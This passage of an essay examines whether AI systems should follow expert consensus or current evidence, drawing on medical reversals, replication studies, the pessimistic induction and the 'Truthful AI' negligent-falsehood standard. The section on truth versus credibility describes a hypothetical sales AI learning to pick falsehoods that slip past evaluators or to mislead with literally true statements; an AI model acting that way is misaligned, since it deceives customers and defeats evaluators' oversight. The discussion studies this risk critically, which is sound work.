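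Expert opinion mostly lagged the evidence here, by about a year. The reasons for the delay are disputed. Jimenez and colleagues blame Chapin's old mistake, the cost of protective measures and the embarrassment of a public reversal. Several of them had argued for airborne transmission in 2020, so they were describing a dispute they had taken part in. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* notes that protective equipment was scarce, and that WHO understood the word "airborne" in an unusual way. Its Director-General said in February 2020 that the virus was airborne, then apologised for using "the military word". *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* treats most opponents of the airborne theory as sincere, and attributes their position partly to a preference for trial results over reasoning about mechanisms.

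It also matters which experts lagged behind the evidence. Many scientists who study airborne particles already thought in early 2020 that COVID-19 probably spread through the air. An AI that denied this because WHO did could have claimed to be following the experts, but so could an AI that agreed with those scientists.

| Accepted view | When the evidence turned | When opinion followed | Type of error |
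|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding helps pneumonia patients | 1828 to mid-1850s | About 1860 | Misleading evidence, then lagging opinion |
| Continents do not move | Mid-1950s to 1966, or the 1920s according to Oreskes | 1966 to 1968 | Disputed |
| COVID-19 is not airborne | During 2020 | April to December 2021 | Mostly lagging opinion |

In all three cases, the evidence was mixed for a time, and the right answer was "we don't know". Many experts were too confident during that period, even where it is unclear whether they should already have changed their minds.

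### How often accepted claims fail

These cases are famous because experts were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. The best-known attempts to count such errors come from medicine. *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice turned out to be no better than a simpler or older alternative, which Prasad and colleagues call a reversal. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

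Later counts used more journals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among more than 3,000 randomised trials, or about 13%. Many trials test new treatments, so this is not the share of established practices that fail. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found another 64 in three cancer journals. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* compared seven studies that had searched the literature for low-value practices, and their rates ranged from 16% to 46%. The lowest rate came from John Ioannidis's study of 45 highly cited papers that claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects in another seven.

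Prasad's 40% describes practices that researchers chose to test, and they tend to test practices they already doubt, so the share of all medical practices that are useless may be much lower. Suppose medicine has 1,000 established practices and 50 of them are useless. Researchers test 100, and because their doubts are well founded, these include 40 of the 50 useless ones. Their trials will reverse 40% of the practices tested, although only 5% of all practices are useless. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results, which would raise the figure further. And a practice can be common without experts agreeing that it works.

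Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, avoided part of this problem by starting with published conclusions rather than reversals. They took 474 conclusions about two liver diseases, hepatitis and cirrhosis, from articles published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000, a panel of experts judged 285 (60%) still true, 91 obsolete and 98 (21%) false. Clough, in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, reports a "half-life of truth" of 45 years.

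The half-life describes the share of conclusions that experts still endorsed, not truth in the minimal sense, which does not decay. Some of the conclusions they dropped were out of date rather than false. The panel also judged conclusions by the medical opinion of 2000, so any error that experts still shared would have counted as a surviving truth. Most importantly, each conclusion came from a single article, and nobody checked whether other specialists had ever agreed with it.

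Large replication projects test published findings against new data instead of later opinion. In one of the largest and the most recent, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to psychology. The replications usually had enough data to detect an effect of the original size. The researchers counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant result in the same direction, and by that measure 49% of the papers replicated. Another 10% gave a significant result in the opposite direction, and the rest mostly showed no clear effect. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the share of variation it accounted for fell from about 6% to 1%.

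The replication rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions, and their results ranged from 29% to 75%. Results in laboratory biology also vary this way. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of 47 biomedical experiments had replicated, depending on the criterion. A failed replication does not show that the original claim was false, because the new study may have missed a real effect by chance or differed in some important way, and a successful replication can repeat the original study's mistakes.

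These projects are good evidence of how far to trust a single new finding, which is useful for an AI that summarises recent papers. They are much weaker evidence about claims in textbooks. Tyner and colleagues sampled individual positive results, many of which other researchers may never have believed, whereas a settled consensus normally rests on many studies. We should expect a consensus to fail less often, but we can't work out how much less often from the replication rates.

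To measure directly how often expert consensus is wrong, researchers would need to choose a past date, draw a random sample of claims that nearly all relevant experts accepted then, and check them decades later. The sample would have to include dull claims, such as that the liver produces bile. Even then, researchers would count only the errors that somebody had discovered.

### The pessimistic induction

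Philosophers have used the history of science to argue that even well-established theories are probably false. The best-known version, the pessimistic induction, goes back to a 1981 paper by the philosopher Larry Laudan. In its usual form it runs:

1. Many past scientific theories were successful, meaning that they explained and predicted observations well.
2. Most of those theories were false.
3. Present theories are like them in the respects that matter.
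4. So most successful present theories are probably false too.

One of Laudan's examples is the theory that light is a wave in the ether, an invisible substance that fills all of space. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a prize. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, noticed that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. The theory had made a surprising and correct prediction, but physicists now think the ether doesn't exist.

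The argument relies on premise 2, which requires us to know that the old theories were false. We know this only because we trust later science. A defender can fairly reply that the argument merely shows that if we trust later science, successful theories have a poor record. But that record may be better than it looks.

One reason is that Laudan's list is not a random sample. He chose about a dozen theories to show that a successful theory can be false. They do show that, but we can't use them to estimate what share of successful theories are false. Most science is also recent. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach points out that the amount of scientific work has grown exponentially. If it doubles every twenty years, then seven-eighths of all the work ever done took place in the last sixty years. A sample drawn evenly across that work would contain few theories from Fresnel's time. But recent theories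 have also had less time to fail.

The philosopher Peter Lewis found another problem, with base rates. Suppose that 1,000 theories competed in the past, that only 20 were true, and that 95% of the true theories and 5% of the false ones were successful. Then 19 true theories and 49 false ones were successful, so 72% of the successful theories were false, even though success was a good sign of truth. If half of today's 1,000 theories are true and the success rates are the same, 475 true theories and 25 false ones are successful, so 95% of the successful theories are true. A bad record in the past is therefore compatible with a good one now. But this supports trusting today's theories only if we have an independent reason to think that the share of true theories has risen.

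Others reply that the successful parts of old theories often survive. Physicists still use Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, but they have abandoned his ether. On this view, the theory succeeded because of the equations and didn't need the ether. But it is hard to tell beforehand which parts of a theory are necessary. Nineteenth-century physicists thought a wave obviously needed something to travel through, and only later physics showed that light does not. As *Second level evidence for future proof science* acknowledges, arguing from a theory's success often does little to identify which claims will last.

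The pessimistic induction is also mainly about deep theories, such as what light or heat consists of. It gives much less reason to doubt that the liver produces bile or that Jupiter has more than four moons. Most questions people ask an AI are closer to these than to questions about the nature of light.

### Vickers's 95% criterion

The philosopher Peter Vickers accepts that scientists have been badly wrong. His examples in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* include the Sun going round the Earth, reading people's mental abilities from their skulls, and the opposition to continental drift. But he thinks we can identify claims that will last. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he calls a claim "future-proof" if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim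 meeting these conditions has ever been overturned.

Vickers recommends looking at scientists' agreement rather than weighing the evidence ourselves, because the evidence for a major claim is often so large, and spread over so many specialities, that no single scientist could master it. This use of agreement is stricter than counting heads and partly resembles Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus. But unlike Miller's conditions, which concern what the agreement is based on, Vickers's test can be applied without examining the evidence.

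The criterion does fairly well on the three historical cases. Before the 1960s, continental drift had prominent supporters in South Africa and Britain, so the view that continents are fixed would probably have fallen short of 95% agreement in an international survey. The claim that COVID-19 was not airborne would have failed the criterion if the survey had included scientists who study airborne particles. Bloodletting is harder to judge, because physicians widely believed in it, but the profession in 1820 was far less diverse than a modern scientific community.

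These judgements would have been harder to make at the time. Nobody surveyed geologists in 1930, and someone has to decide who belongs to the relevant community. If a survey in early 2020 had covered only infection-control specialists, agreement with the denial might have been much closer to 95%. A defender of the criterion can also explain away any failed consensus afterwards by saying that the community wasn't diverse enough.

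A record with no failures is stronger evidence when there were more chances to fail. Suppose *n* independent claims have met the criterion, and each had a probability *p* of being overturned by now. The chance that none was overturned is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at least 5% as long as *p* is below about 3/*n*. A perfect record over 100 claims is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and one over 1,000 claims with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Vickers says there has been "enormous opportunity" for failure, and there are certainly many claims of this kind. But they often depend on each other, and most large, international scientific communities are less than a century old.

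The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that peer review, competition for grants and large research projects have made modern science more cautious about exploring radical alternatives. If so, near-unanimous agreement today could partly reflect a lack of serious rival theories. Such agreement would still be strong evidence that the heart pumps blood, which people can check in many separate ways, but weaker evidence for a theory that only a few expensive experiments can test.

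A developer could reasonably let an AI state claims without qualification if they meet Vickers's criterion. But on most difficult questions, no claim will meet it. In March 2020 neither "COVID-19 is airborne" nor "COVID-19 is not airborne" would have won 95% agreement in a broad enough survey of scientists, and hospitals still had to decide which masks their staff should wear.

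## Reasonable correctness on current evidence

Under the **evidence standard**, an AI's statement is acceptable if it was reasonably correct on the evidence available when the AI made it. An AI can meet this standard before there is a settled consensus. In March 2020, for example, it could have told a hospital choosing masks that COVID-19 might well spread through the air, that studies had not yet settled the matter, and that better masks were a sensible precaution. A flat denial that COVID-19 was airborne would not have met the standard.

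This brief version of the rule leaves open how likely to be true a statement must be, whose evidence counts, and how well a system should weigh that evidence. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, makes the fullest attempt to answer these questions, with a rule against negligent falsehoods and a procedure for applying it.

### A rule for speakers

Evans and colleagues keep the minimal sense of truth, in which the truth of "bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" depends on what causes ulcers, not on what anyone has found out. They consider evidence only when asking whether to blame a system for what it said. A system can say something false without being at fault, much as a driver can hit a cyclist without having been careless.

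*New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper about false statements that AI systems generate, defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence. On that definition, some misinformation is true, and a claim can stop being misinformation because the evidence changes, even if the thing it describes does not. That may suit researchers who study how claims spread, but using "misinformation" in this sense as a synonym for "falsehood" would be confusing.

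Evans and colleagues give two reasons not to penalise every falsehood. First, people often don't know which statements are false, so evaluators can act only against "suspected falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. Second, they think it would be unfair to penalise a system for making a statement if all the information available to it indicated that the statement was true.

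*Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), by Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, adds a practical reason. Anyone can get a model to say something false by probing the limits of its knowledge, so developers cannot expect to eliminate falsehoods altogether. But a system has what it needs to avoid negligent falsehoods. Hilton tentatively proposed that, in ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims a system makes without hedging should not be negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to elicit one in ten exchanges. However, negligence is harder to identify than falsity, and Hilton thought the criteria in *Truthful AI* were not yet precise enough to train a model on.

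### How evaluators would judge a statement

Evaluators first have to decide what the statement means. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest, and false if it means largest by volume. Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each reading by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. If 80% of listeners would think of height (score 1) and 20% of volume (score 0), the statement scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. When a statement contains several claims, evaluators check each claim, reading it in the context of the others.

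Evaluators then give the statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. For a clear claim, the score is the probability that the claim is true. For a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", it is a looser measure of how close the claim is to the truth. Evaluators use everything they know when they judge, including anything people discovered after the system made the statement.

To judge negligence, they ignore those later discoveries and consider only the information that the system could easily have obtained when it spoke, plus anything its developer or owner should reasonably have given it. For example, a company that sells antacids could not excuse its chatbot by keeping medical journals away from it. They also allow for how well AI systems of the time could understand the subject. They ignore why the system made the statement. If it repeated an outside source that it had good reason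 to trust, it was not negligent, though the source may have been.

To put a number on this, evaluators could train a varied group of benchmark AI systems to predict accuracy scores, and limit the computing resources of those systems so that the comparison is fair. Call the evaluators' own score *g*, the benchmark systems' score *b*, and the lowest acceptable score *t*. Evaluators condemn a statement as a negligent falsehood only if

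*g* < *t* and *b* < *t*.

So evaluators accept a statement if either *g* or *b* is high. If an astronomer said in 1800 that "Jupiter has exactly four moons", the statement would get a *g* of nearly zero today. But a benchmark system limited to the evidence of 1800 would have given it a high *b*, so the mistake was excusable. If *b* is low and *g* is high, the statement had little support when it was made but has turned out to be probably true, and evaluators accept it too.

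The threshold depends on the setting and on how confidently the system made the statement. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if the system presented it as certain. Stated probabilities need a special rule. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance of rain, the evaluators think 90% was right, and the benchmark systems gave 50%. The system's estimate was closer to 90% than the benchmark's, so it did better than the benchmark and was not negligent.

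Evans and colleagues also describe a method that needs no scores, in which evaluators compare the statement with what similar AI systems say in the same situation. For example, a sales system might claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly every other system would have been more accurate or said "I don't know". But the method fails if every company's sales system has the same incentive to exaggerate, or if the market has only one system.

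Either method would be expensive to apply to every sentence an AI produces. Evaluators could instead use software that is cheap to run to predict what a full investigation would conclude, and investigate fully only when the prediction is uncertain or somebody is willing to pay for the investigation.

### Why the bar is not the system's own ability

Evans and colleagues reject judging each system by what that system could have worked out. Although this standard might seem fairer, it would reward companies for deploying systems that are weak or look weak. For example, a chatbot too crude to understand ultraviolet light could make any claim about hats and still meet the standard. With an outside benchmark, a company gains nothing by making its own system less capable.

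This rule is easier for weak systems to meet than it sounds, because they can always say less. A system doesn't have to be able to answer every question, only to identify the ones it can't answer. If it declines to answer or states its uncertainty, it avoids the worst kind of falsehood.

The standard also gets stricter as AI improves. Evaluators would keep updating the benchmark systems, so most of them would come to avoid mistakes that most earlier systems would have made. For example, language models of GPT-3's time often made multiplication mistakes like GPT-3's, but such mistakes would be hard to excuse today. Evaluators could also raise the threshold *t* directly.

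Evans and colleagues want the standard to rise partly because more capable systems can mislead people more skilfully without breaking a fixed rule. They would start with a lenient standard because one that no affordable system can meet would rule out AI for most uses. But where falsehoods do exceptional harm, they would consider a minimum standard that applies regardless of what current AI can achieve, even if this means that nobody can use AI for the task yet.

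### Stomach ulcers in 1980, 1985 and 1995

The history of ulcer research gives the procedure a harder test than Jupiter's moons do, because the evidence changed direction within about fifteen years. Take two statements, both without any hedging: "Stress and acid cause most stomach ulcers" and "Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers". ("Stomach ulcers" here has its everyday sense, which includes ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach.)

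In 1980 the case that acid caused ulcers looked strong. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports that the surgeon Lester Dragstedt had shown that very high acidity could produce ulcers by itself. In the 1940s he introduced an operation to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, and it remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors thought that stress and personality contributed too.

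The evidence that bacteria cause stomach ulcers looked weak. Researchers had seen bacteria in ulcers as early as 1875, but others could not replicate early attempts to identify a responsible species, and most researchers thought that any bacteria arrived after the ulcer had formed. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. He used a staining method unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, despite a warning in a paper he cited. Radomski and colleagues concluded from the literature of the decade before Palmer's study that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory, though his study is usually given as the main reason they did so.

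There were a few hints to the contrary. *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism*, a review, traces the first suggestions of a link between this bacterium and ulcers to Steer in 1975 and Robin Warren in 1979. Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, kept noticing spiral bacteria in samples of stomach lining. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician looking for a research project, joined him in 1981.

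*The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) reports that Marshall and Warren then examined samples from 100 patients without knowing their diagnoses. They found the bacteria in all the patients with duodenal ulcers and 80% of those with stomach ulcers. At first they could not grow the organism, because technicians discarded the culture plates after two days. Over the long Easter weekend of 1982, the staff were busy with an outbreak and left the plates alone, and by Tuesday colonies had grown.

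Marshall and Warren published short letters in *The Lancet* in June 1983 and the full study in June 1984, after the editor had struggled to find reviewers who thought it was important. An accompanying editorial called the work "very important indeed" if the bacteria turned out to be the cause. Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria. By the tenth day his stomach was severely inflamed, and he published the result in 1985. This showed that the bacteria could inflame a healthy stomach, but Marshall was only one subject and had not developed an ulcer.

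The decisive evidence came from treatment trials, which had shown by the early 1990s that ulcers seldom returned once antibiotics had cleared the infection. This would be hard to explain if the bacteria were harmless. In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded in *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease* (1994) that infected ulcer patients needed antimicrobial drugs. BioWorld, a trade news service, remarked that the data behind the panel's conclusions had long been available. In *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1997), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) attributed at least 90% of ulcers to the infection.

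The table applies the two-stage test, with a threshold of 0.7, to illustrative scores. For simplicity, the scores are chosen so that evaluators and benchmark systems agree when both have the same evidence.

| Statement | Year of statement | Score on the evidence of that year | Verdict that year | Score on the evidence of 1995 | Verdict in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress and acid cause most ulcers | 1980 | 0.85 | Acceptable | 0.10 | Acceptable: false, but not negligent |
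| Bacteria cause most ulcers | 1980 | 0.03 | Negligent | 0.95 | Cleared |
| Stress and acid cause most ulcers | 1985 | 0.40 | Negligent | 0.10 | Negligent |
| Bacteria cause most ulcers | 1985 | 0.40 | Negligent | 0.95 | Cleared |
| Stress and acid cause most ulcers | 1995 | 0.10 | Negligent | 0.10 | Negligent |
| Bacteria cause most ulcers | 1995 | 0.95 | Acceptable | 0.95 | Acceptable |

The score of 0.10 for stress and acid in 1995 depends on how "cause" is interpreted. Most listeners would take the statement to name the main cause, but somebody who reads "cause" as "contribute to" could defend it, because ulcers generally need acid and stress seems to raise the risk of getting one. A CDC page about myths, in *Helicobacter pylori and Peptic Ulcer Disease*, says that stress and diet can irritate an ulcer but do not cause it.

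The 1980 claim about bacteria is a hard case because it was true but had very little evidence to support it. Under the evidence standard stated at the start of this section, the claim was unacceptable and remains so whatever anyone discovers later. Under the two-stage test, evaluators in 1980 would have judged it unacceptable, but evaluators in 1995 would have accepted it. Evans and colleagues suggest removing or reversing the penalty in such cases where feasible, which fits their aim of reducing the number of actual falsehoods. Doing so does little to encourage wild guesses, since if a system makes a hundred claims that each have a 3% chance of being true, about 97 will be false and stay penalized.

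Evaluators in 1995 would therefore accept both statements from 1980, although the statements contradict each other. They would accept one because the evidence of the time supported it and the other because it was true, so "acceptable" cannot mean "true" here.

The verdicts for 1985 are the least secure. If you think Marshall and Warren's work had already given the bacterial explanation a probability of 0.75, an unqualified statement of it passes. Many gastroenterologists would still have given stress and acid 0.85, since the profession took several years after 1983 to accept the bacterial explanation. If evaluators had taken their scores from those specialists, they would have trained the benchmark systems to score the explanations the same way, and the test would have measured agreement with expert opinion. So the two-stage test is an evidence standard only if the people who set the scores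 examine the evidence themselves.

Whether a system's answer was reasonable also depends on the evidence available to it. In late 1982, a system with access to the Perth hospital's results would have had good reason to take the bacterial theory of ulcers seriously, months before a system that read only published journals. By 1995 there was ample published evidence, yet according to the CDC, 72% of the American public did not know that ulcers were linked to infection. A system that repeated the public's view that year would have been negligent.

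### Confidence and caveats

In 1985, a system could have given a patient a straight, well-supported answer about ulcers, even though a strict reading of the table implies that nobody could. It could have said that most specialists blamed acid, that a new study had found bacteria in nearly all of its ulcer patients, and that nobody yet knew whether the bacteria were the cause.

Evans and colleagues make the same point with the minimum wage. Economists disagree about its effect on employment without either side making an obvious error. Evaluators who cannot settle such a question could treat an overconfident answer such as "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" as negligent. They would allow a system to say that minimum wage laws do not *seem* to reduce employment much in most places, if it added that many people disagree with its interpretation. The system could also report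 surveys of economists or summarise the main arguments, much as a well-informed journalist would, since evaluators can check those directly.

The permission also covers views that nearly everybody rejects. A system could say "It seems to me that the Earth is flat" if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evaluators can be wrong about supposedly settled questions, and people need to be able to explore alternatives to find out. A rule against disagreeing with the consensus on ulcers in 1982 would have silenced Marshall and Warren.

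A weakness of the flat-earth example is that "It seems to me" is a claim about the system. The claim is false if the system's internal states and behaviour indicate that it takes the Earth to be round, but evaluators would have trouble proving this. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that such statements are hard to check, and that a lack of confidence may not protect some users from skilful deception. They suggest that a system that contradicts the consensus might always have to state what the consensus is. The listener would then at least know that there is something to look up.

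A caveat, as Evans and colleagues use the term, conveys uncertainty and also encourages the listener to consult other sources. A system that says it has weighed all the evidence and puts the chance that God exists at exactly 72% gives a probability, but it also implies that nobody need look any further. Evans and colleagues conclude that less confidence always makes a statement less likely to be a negligent falsehood. This correctly describes their rule, but caution can also mislead people. If a medical system that is usually well informed says it has no idea whether two drugs interact, a patient may reasonably infer that there is no well-known danger. If there is one, the patient would have been better off with a blunt warning.

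Critics have raised two further objections to relying on caveats. One is that people often dispute whether a question is controversial. Disagreement from the other side looks like bad faith to a committed partisan, so even a carefully hedged statement of that side's view seems unacceptable. The other is that caveats can rely on mistaken authorities. During the pandemic, for example, some social media platforms labelled posts as misleading because they contradicted health authorities that were themselves wrong.

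Evans and colleagues count a question as settled if the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly agree, even if others dispute it. This test works well for the shape of the Earth and for evolution, which is politically contested in places but which biologists don't seriously doubt. It works badly for new questions. In 1984, very few people had investigated stomach bacteria thoroughly, so an evaluator who asked "the experts" would have reached mostly people who hadn't.

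Evans and colleagues' better defence is that mistakes about what is settled do less harm when hedged statements are always allowed. If evaluators in 1984 had wrongly declared the acid theory settled, a system could still have described the evidence for bacteria, so long as it noted the disagreement. This answers the objection unless evaluators punish the hedged version as well. In discussion of the paper, Evans and colleagues also proposed that standards could be voluntary and that people could choose among competing evaluation bodies, though the problem then becomes which body to choose.

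The other objection is that systems would add so many caveats that nobody would read them, just as nobody reads terms of service. Evans and colleagues reply that people see terms of service once but would see caveats in every conversation, and would be so irritated that developers would have to cut them back. Users would also learn to value a system that rarely hedges, because its unhedged claims have to be closer to the truth to meet the standard.

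Users' irritation with caveats is a good answer to the worry that developers will include too many, but it would also push them towards too few. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI products still encourage people to assume that a polished answer is correct, and that even people who write about AI for a living have published quotations that a chatbot invented. Users can tell at once that a caveat is annoying, but they may never find out that an answer needed one. So their preferences will not produce the right number of caveats unless evaluators also penalise overconfidence.

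Companies have mostly settled on one warning for everything. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI-written search summaries falsely described two publishers as scams. Google argued that it wasn't liable because it warns users, in a notice under the results, that AI can make mistakes and that they should double-check. The court disagreed, and Google plans to appeal. A year earlier, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia had accepted this kind of argument from OpenAI. According to the law firm Benesch, the court held that ChatGPT's warnings undercut any claim that a reasonable reader would take its output as fact.

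The German result is closer to what the two-stage test requires. A notice that appears under every answer, right or wrong, does not help the reader tell which answers are doubtful, and the system stated the claim about fraud without hesitation. The Georgia court also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, after hearing from the company's expert that it led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes. That finding concerns the company's efforts, whereas under the rule in *Truthful AI*, evaluators would ask whether AI systems of the time could have recognised this statement as probably false, so a company that tried hard could still be at fault.

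### How much worse is a plain falsehood?

Some negligent falsehoods are worse than others. Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise sharply with severity, and to fall mainly on claims that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth. They worry that if evaluators simply averaged a system's accuracy scores, a large number of half-truths could easily outweigh a clear lie. Their suggested remedy is to calculate how bad each claim is as

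(1 − accuracy)^*a*,

where a larger *a* puts more weight on the worst claims. They don't fix a value for *a*. The table compares one plain falsehood, with an accuracy of 0, with four statements that are each 75% accurate.

| *a* | One plain falsehood | Four statements, each 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.016 |

With *a* = 1, the plain falsehood is as bad as the other four statements together. This makes sense if accuracy is a probability, because on average one of the four will be false. With *a* = 4, the plain falsehood is 64 times as bad as the four together. The developer of a system prone to lying would then have a strong reason to prevent lies, and much less reason to worry about honest statements that are slightly inaccurate.

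But a high value of *a* can give blatant falsehoods too much weight. At *a* = 4, 256 statements that are each 75% accurate count as much as one plain falsehood. About 64 of those statements would be false, and someone who relied on them would probably be worse off than someone who heard the single falsehood. A high value of *a* is therefore better for deterring blatant falsehoods than for measuring how often people end up misinformed.

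The formula also leaves out harm. "Paris is in Germany" and "this mushroom is safe to eat", said of a poisonous one, both have an accuracy of 0 and so get the same score, although only the second is likely to kill someone. Blatant falsehoods may even do less damage than subtle ones, because people notice them. Evans and colleagues considered a standard based on harm but decided against it for now, because evaluators would have to trace what happened long after the statement and would miss people who never realised they had been deceived. That is a fair reason not to measure the harm of each statement, but it doesn't justify treating geography and mushrooms alike. The rule already allows stricter thresholds in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

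### Truth or credibility

The most fundamental objection is that evaluators cannot check a statement against the truth directly. They can only judge how credible it is, given what they know. Critics of the proposal argue that a system certified as "truthful" would really be certified only as credible, and that people would trust it more than they should. Worse, developers would train systems to pass the evaluation, and the easiest way to pass may be to become good at seeming right. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target.

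Suppose evaluators catch 98% of false statements. If a system makes mistakes at random, the evaluators will catch nearly all of them. But suppose a sales system could choose among 1,000 falsehoods that would help it sell a hat. About 20 would get past the evaluators, and the system needs only one. If its training rewards both sales and good evaluations, it will tend to find those 20, even if nobody intends to deceive. It could also switch to statements that are literally true but misleading, which the rule doesn't cover and which would work better on customers who had learned to trust it.

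Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a statement may only be suspected of being false. Their full term for what they want to prevent is "negligent suspected-falsehoods", which they shorten because it is cumbersome. The critics are right that the shorter term hides this important qualification, but the same complaint applies to every institution that judges what people say. A court, for example, can convict a witness of perjury only on the evidence before it, and perjury laws are still useful.

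*Truthful AI* replies, in part, that evaluators should treat many of their judgements as provisional and keep revisiting them. Over time this should bring credibility closer to truth, as it did with ulcers. It helps less against the sales system, because under the two-stage test a statement that scored well with the benchmark systems of its time is never negligent, whatever anybody learns later. Later evidence can still clear a true statement that looked false. This rule protects the astronomer of 1800, but it protects a well-chosen lie equally well. Evaluators train the benchmark systems to predict their own scores, so a falsehood that fools the evaluators will often score well with the benchmark too.

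Another reply is that users can ask follow-up questions, which Evans and colleagues call "truthfulness amplification". A customer might ask whether a day of their own research would change their mind much, or whether a named firm of auditors with a public record of past decisions would judge the conversation misleading. A system that has been cherry-picking facts must then admit it, refuse to answer, or state a falsehood that is easier to recognise. This should help a good deal where users are suspicious and the answers can be checked. Most customers buying a hat will not think to ask, so testers would have to ask a system such questions before its release.

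The most promising answer is to look at more than the statement. Evans and colleagues exclude a system's reasons from the test for negligence, but they allow that later, more complex standards might consider whether an untruth was motivated or random. They also suggest that evaluators certifying a whole system might examine whether its training could have rewarded lying. Training is the right thing to examine in the sales system, because evaluators might never identify the 20 falsehoods that get past them, but they could find out that the developer had trained the system on sales figures.

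## Whether a reasonable statement is a true one

Under the evidence standard, an astronomer in 1800 could acceptably say that Jupiter had exactly four moons, although the statement was false. One could avoid this mismatch by defining "true" as "reasonably correct on the evidence available now", since people can only check a statement against evidence. Credibility and truth would then be the same thing, so evaluators could stop worrying that they were certifying only credibility.

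Several philosophers have tried to define truth in terms of evidence, but most set a stricter standard than support from the evidence people have now.

### From Dewey to Wright

The American philosopher John Dewey came closest to the simple definition. In a 1938 book on logic, he used "warranted assertibility" in place of "truth" and "knowledge". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he reserved "true" for claims that had survived a controlled inquiry and thought that an untested claim was neither true nor false. On this view, "Jupiter has a fifth moon" was neither true nor false in August 1892, and Barnard's measurements made it true that September. The logician W. V. Quine complained that Dewey had chosen to do without truth and "limp along with warranted belief".

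In 1878, sixty years before Dewey's book, Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", which takes into account evidence still to come. He later wrote of what investigation *would* lead to if it went on indefinitely, so that truth didn't depend on anyone completing it. By Peirce's definition, the astronomer's statement was already false in 1800, because further observation would overturn it.

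But some evidence disappears before anyone collects it. Galileo had either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head when he was sentenced in 1633, and no future research will tell us which. Hilary Putnam's 1981 definition of truth handles such cases better. *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000) quotes him as defining truth as "an idealization of rational acceptability", so that a true statement is one that would be justified under ideal conditions for judging it. This covers Galileo's hairs, because someone in the courtroom could have counted them. Putnam compared ideal conditions to frictionless surfaces in physics, which nobody can make, and added that we cannot even be certain of having come close enough to ideal conditions.

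Crispin Wright's own proposal, superassertibility, does not rely on ideal conditions. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, says roughly that a statement is superassertible if some available body of information supports it and every achievable enlargement of that information would too. We can start from ordinary evidence, such as Barnard's second night of measurements, and ask whether its support would last. Edwards objects that many tests are not "sure fire" even under ideal conditions. If so, an unlucky run of results could remove the support for a true statement, at least for a while.

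### Three arguments against current evidence

The simple definition is that a claim is true if and only if it is reasonably correct on current evidence. One argument against it is that truth is more stable than evidence. An example is the claim "Jupiter had exactly four moons on 1 January 1800", which includes a date so that later changes to Jupiter itself don't matter.

1. In 1800 the evidence made this claim reasonable.
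2. After Barnard's discovery, the evidence made it unreasonable.
3. So, by the definition, the claim was true in 1800 and had become false by 1893.
4. But nothing that anyone saw in 1892 could change how many moons Jupiter had in 1800.
5. So the definition is wrong.

The only way to avoid the conclusion is to deny step 4, which means accepting that an observation through a telescope in California changed how many moons Jupiter had in the past. Putnam refused to do this. He pointed out that people once had good reason to think the Earth was flat, but it would be absurd to conclude that the Earth has since changed shape. In a passage quoted by Kerr (2013), he wrote that a statement "can be rationally acceptable at a time but not true".

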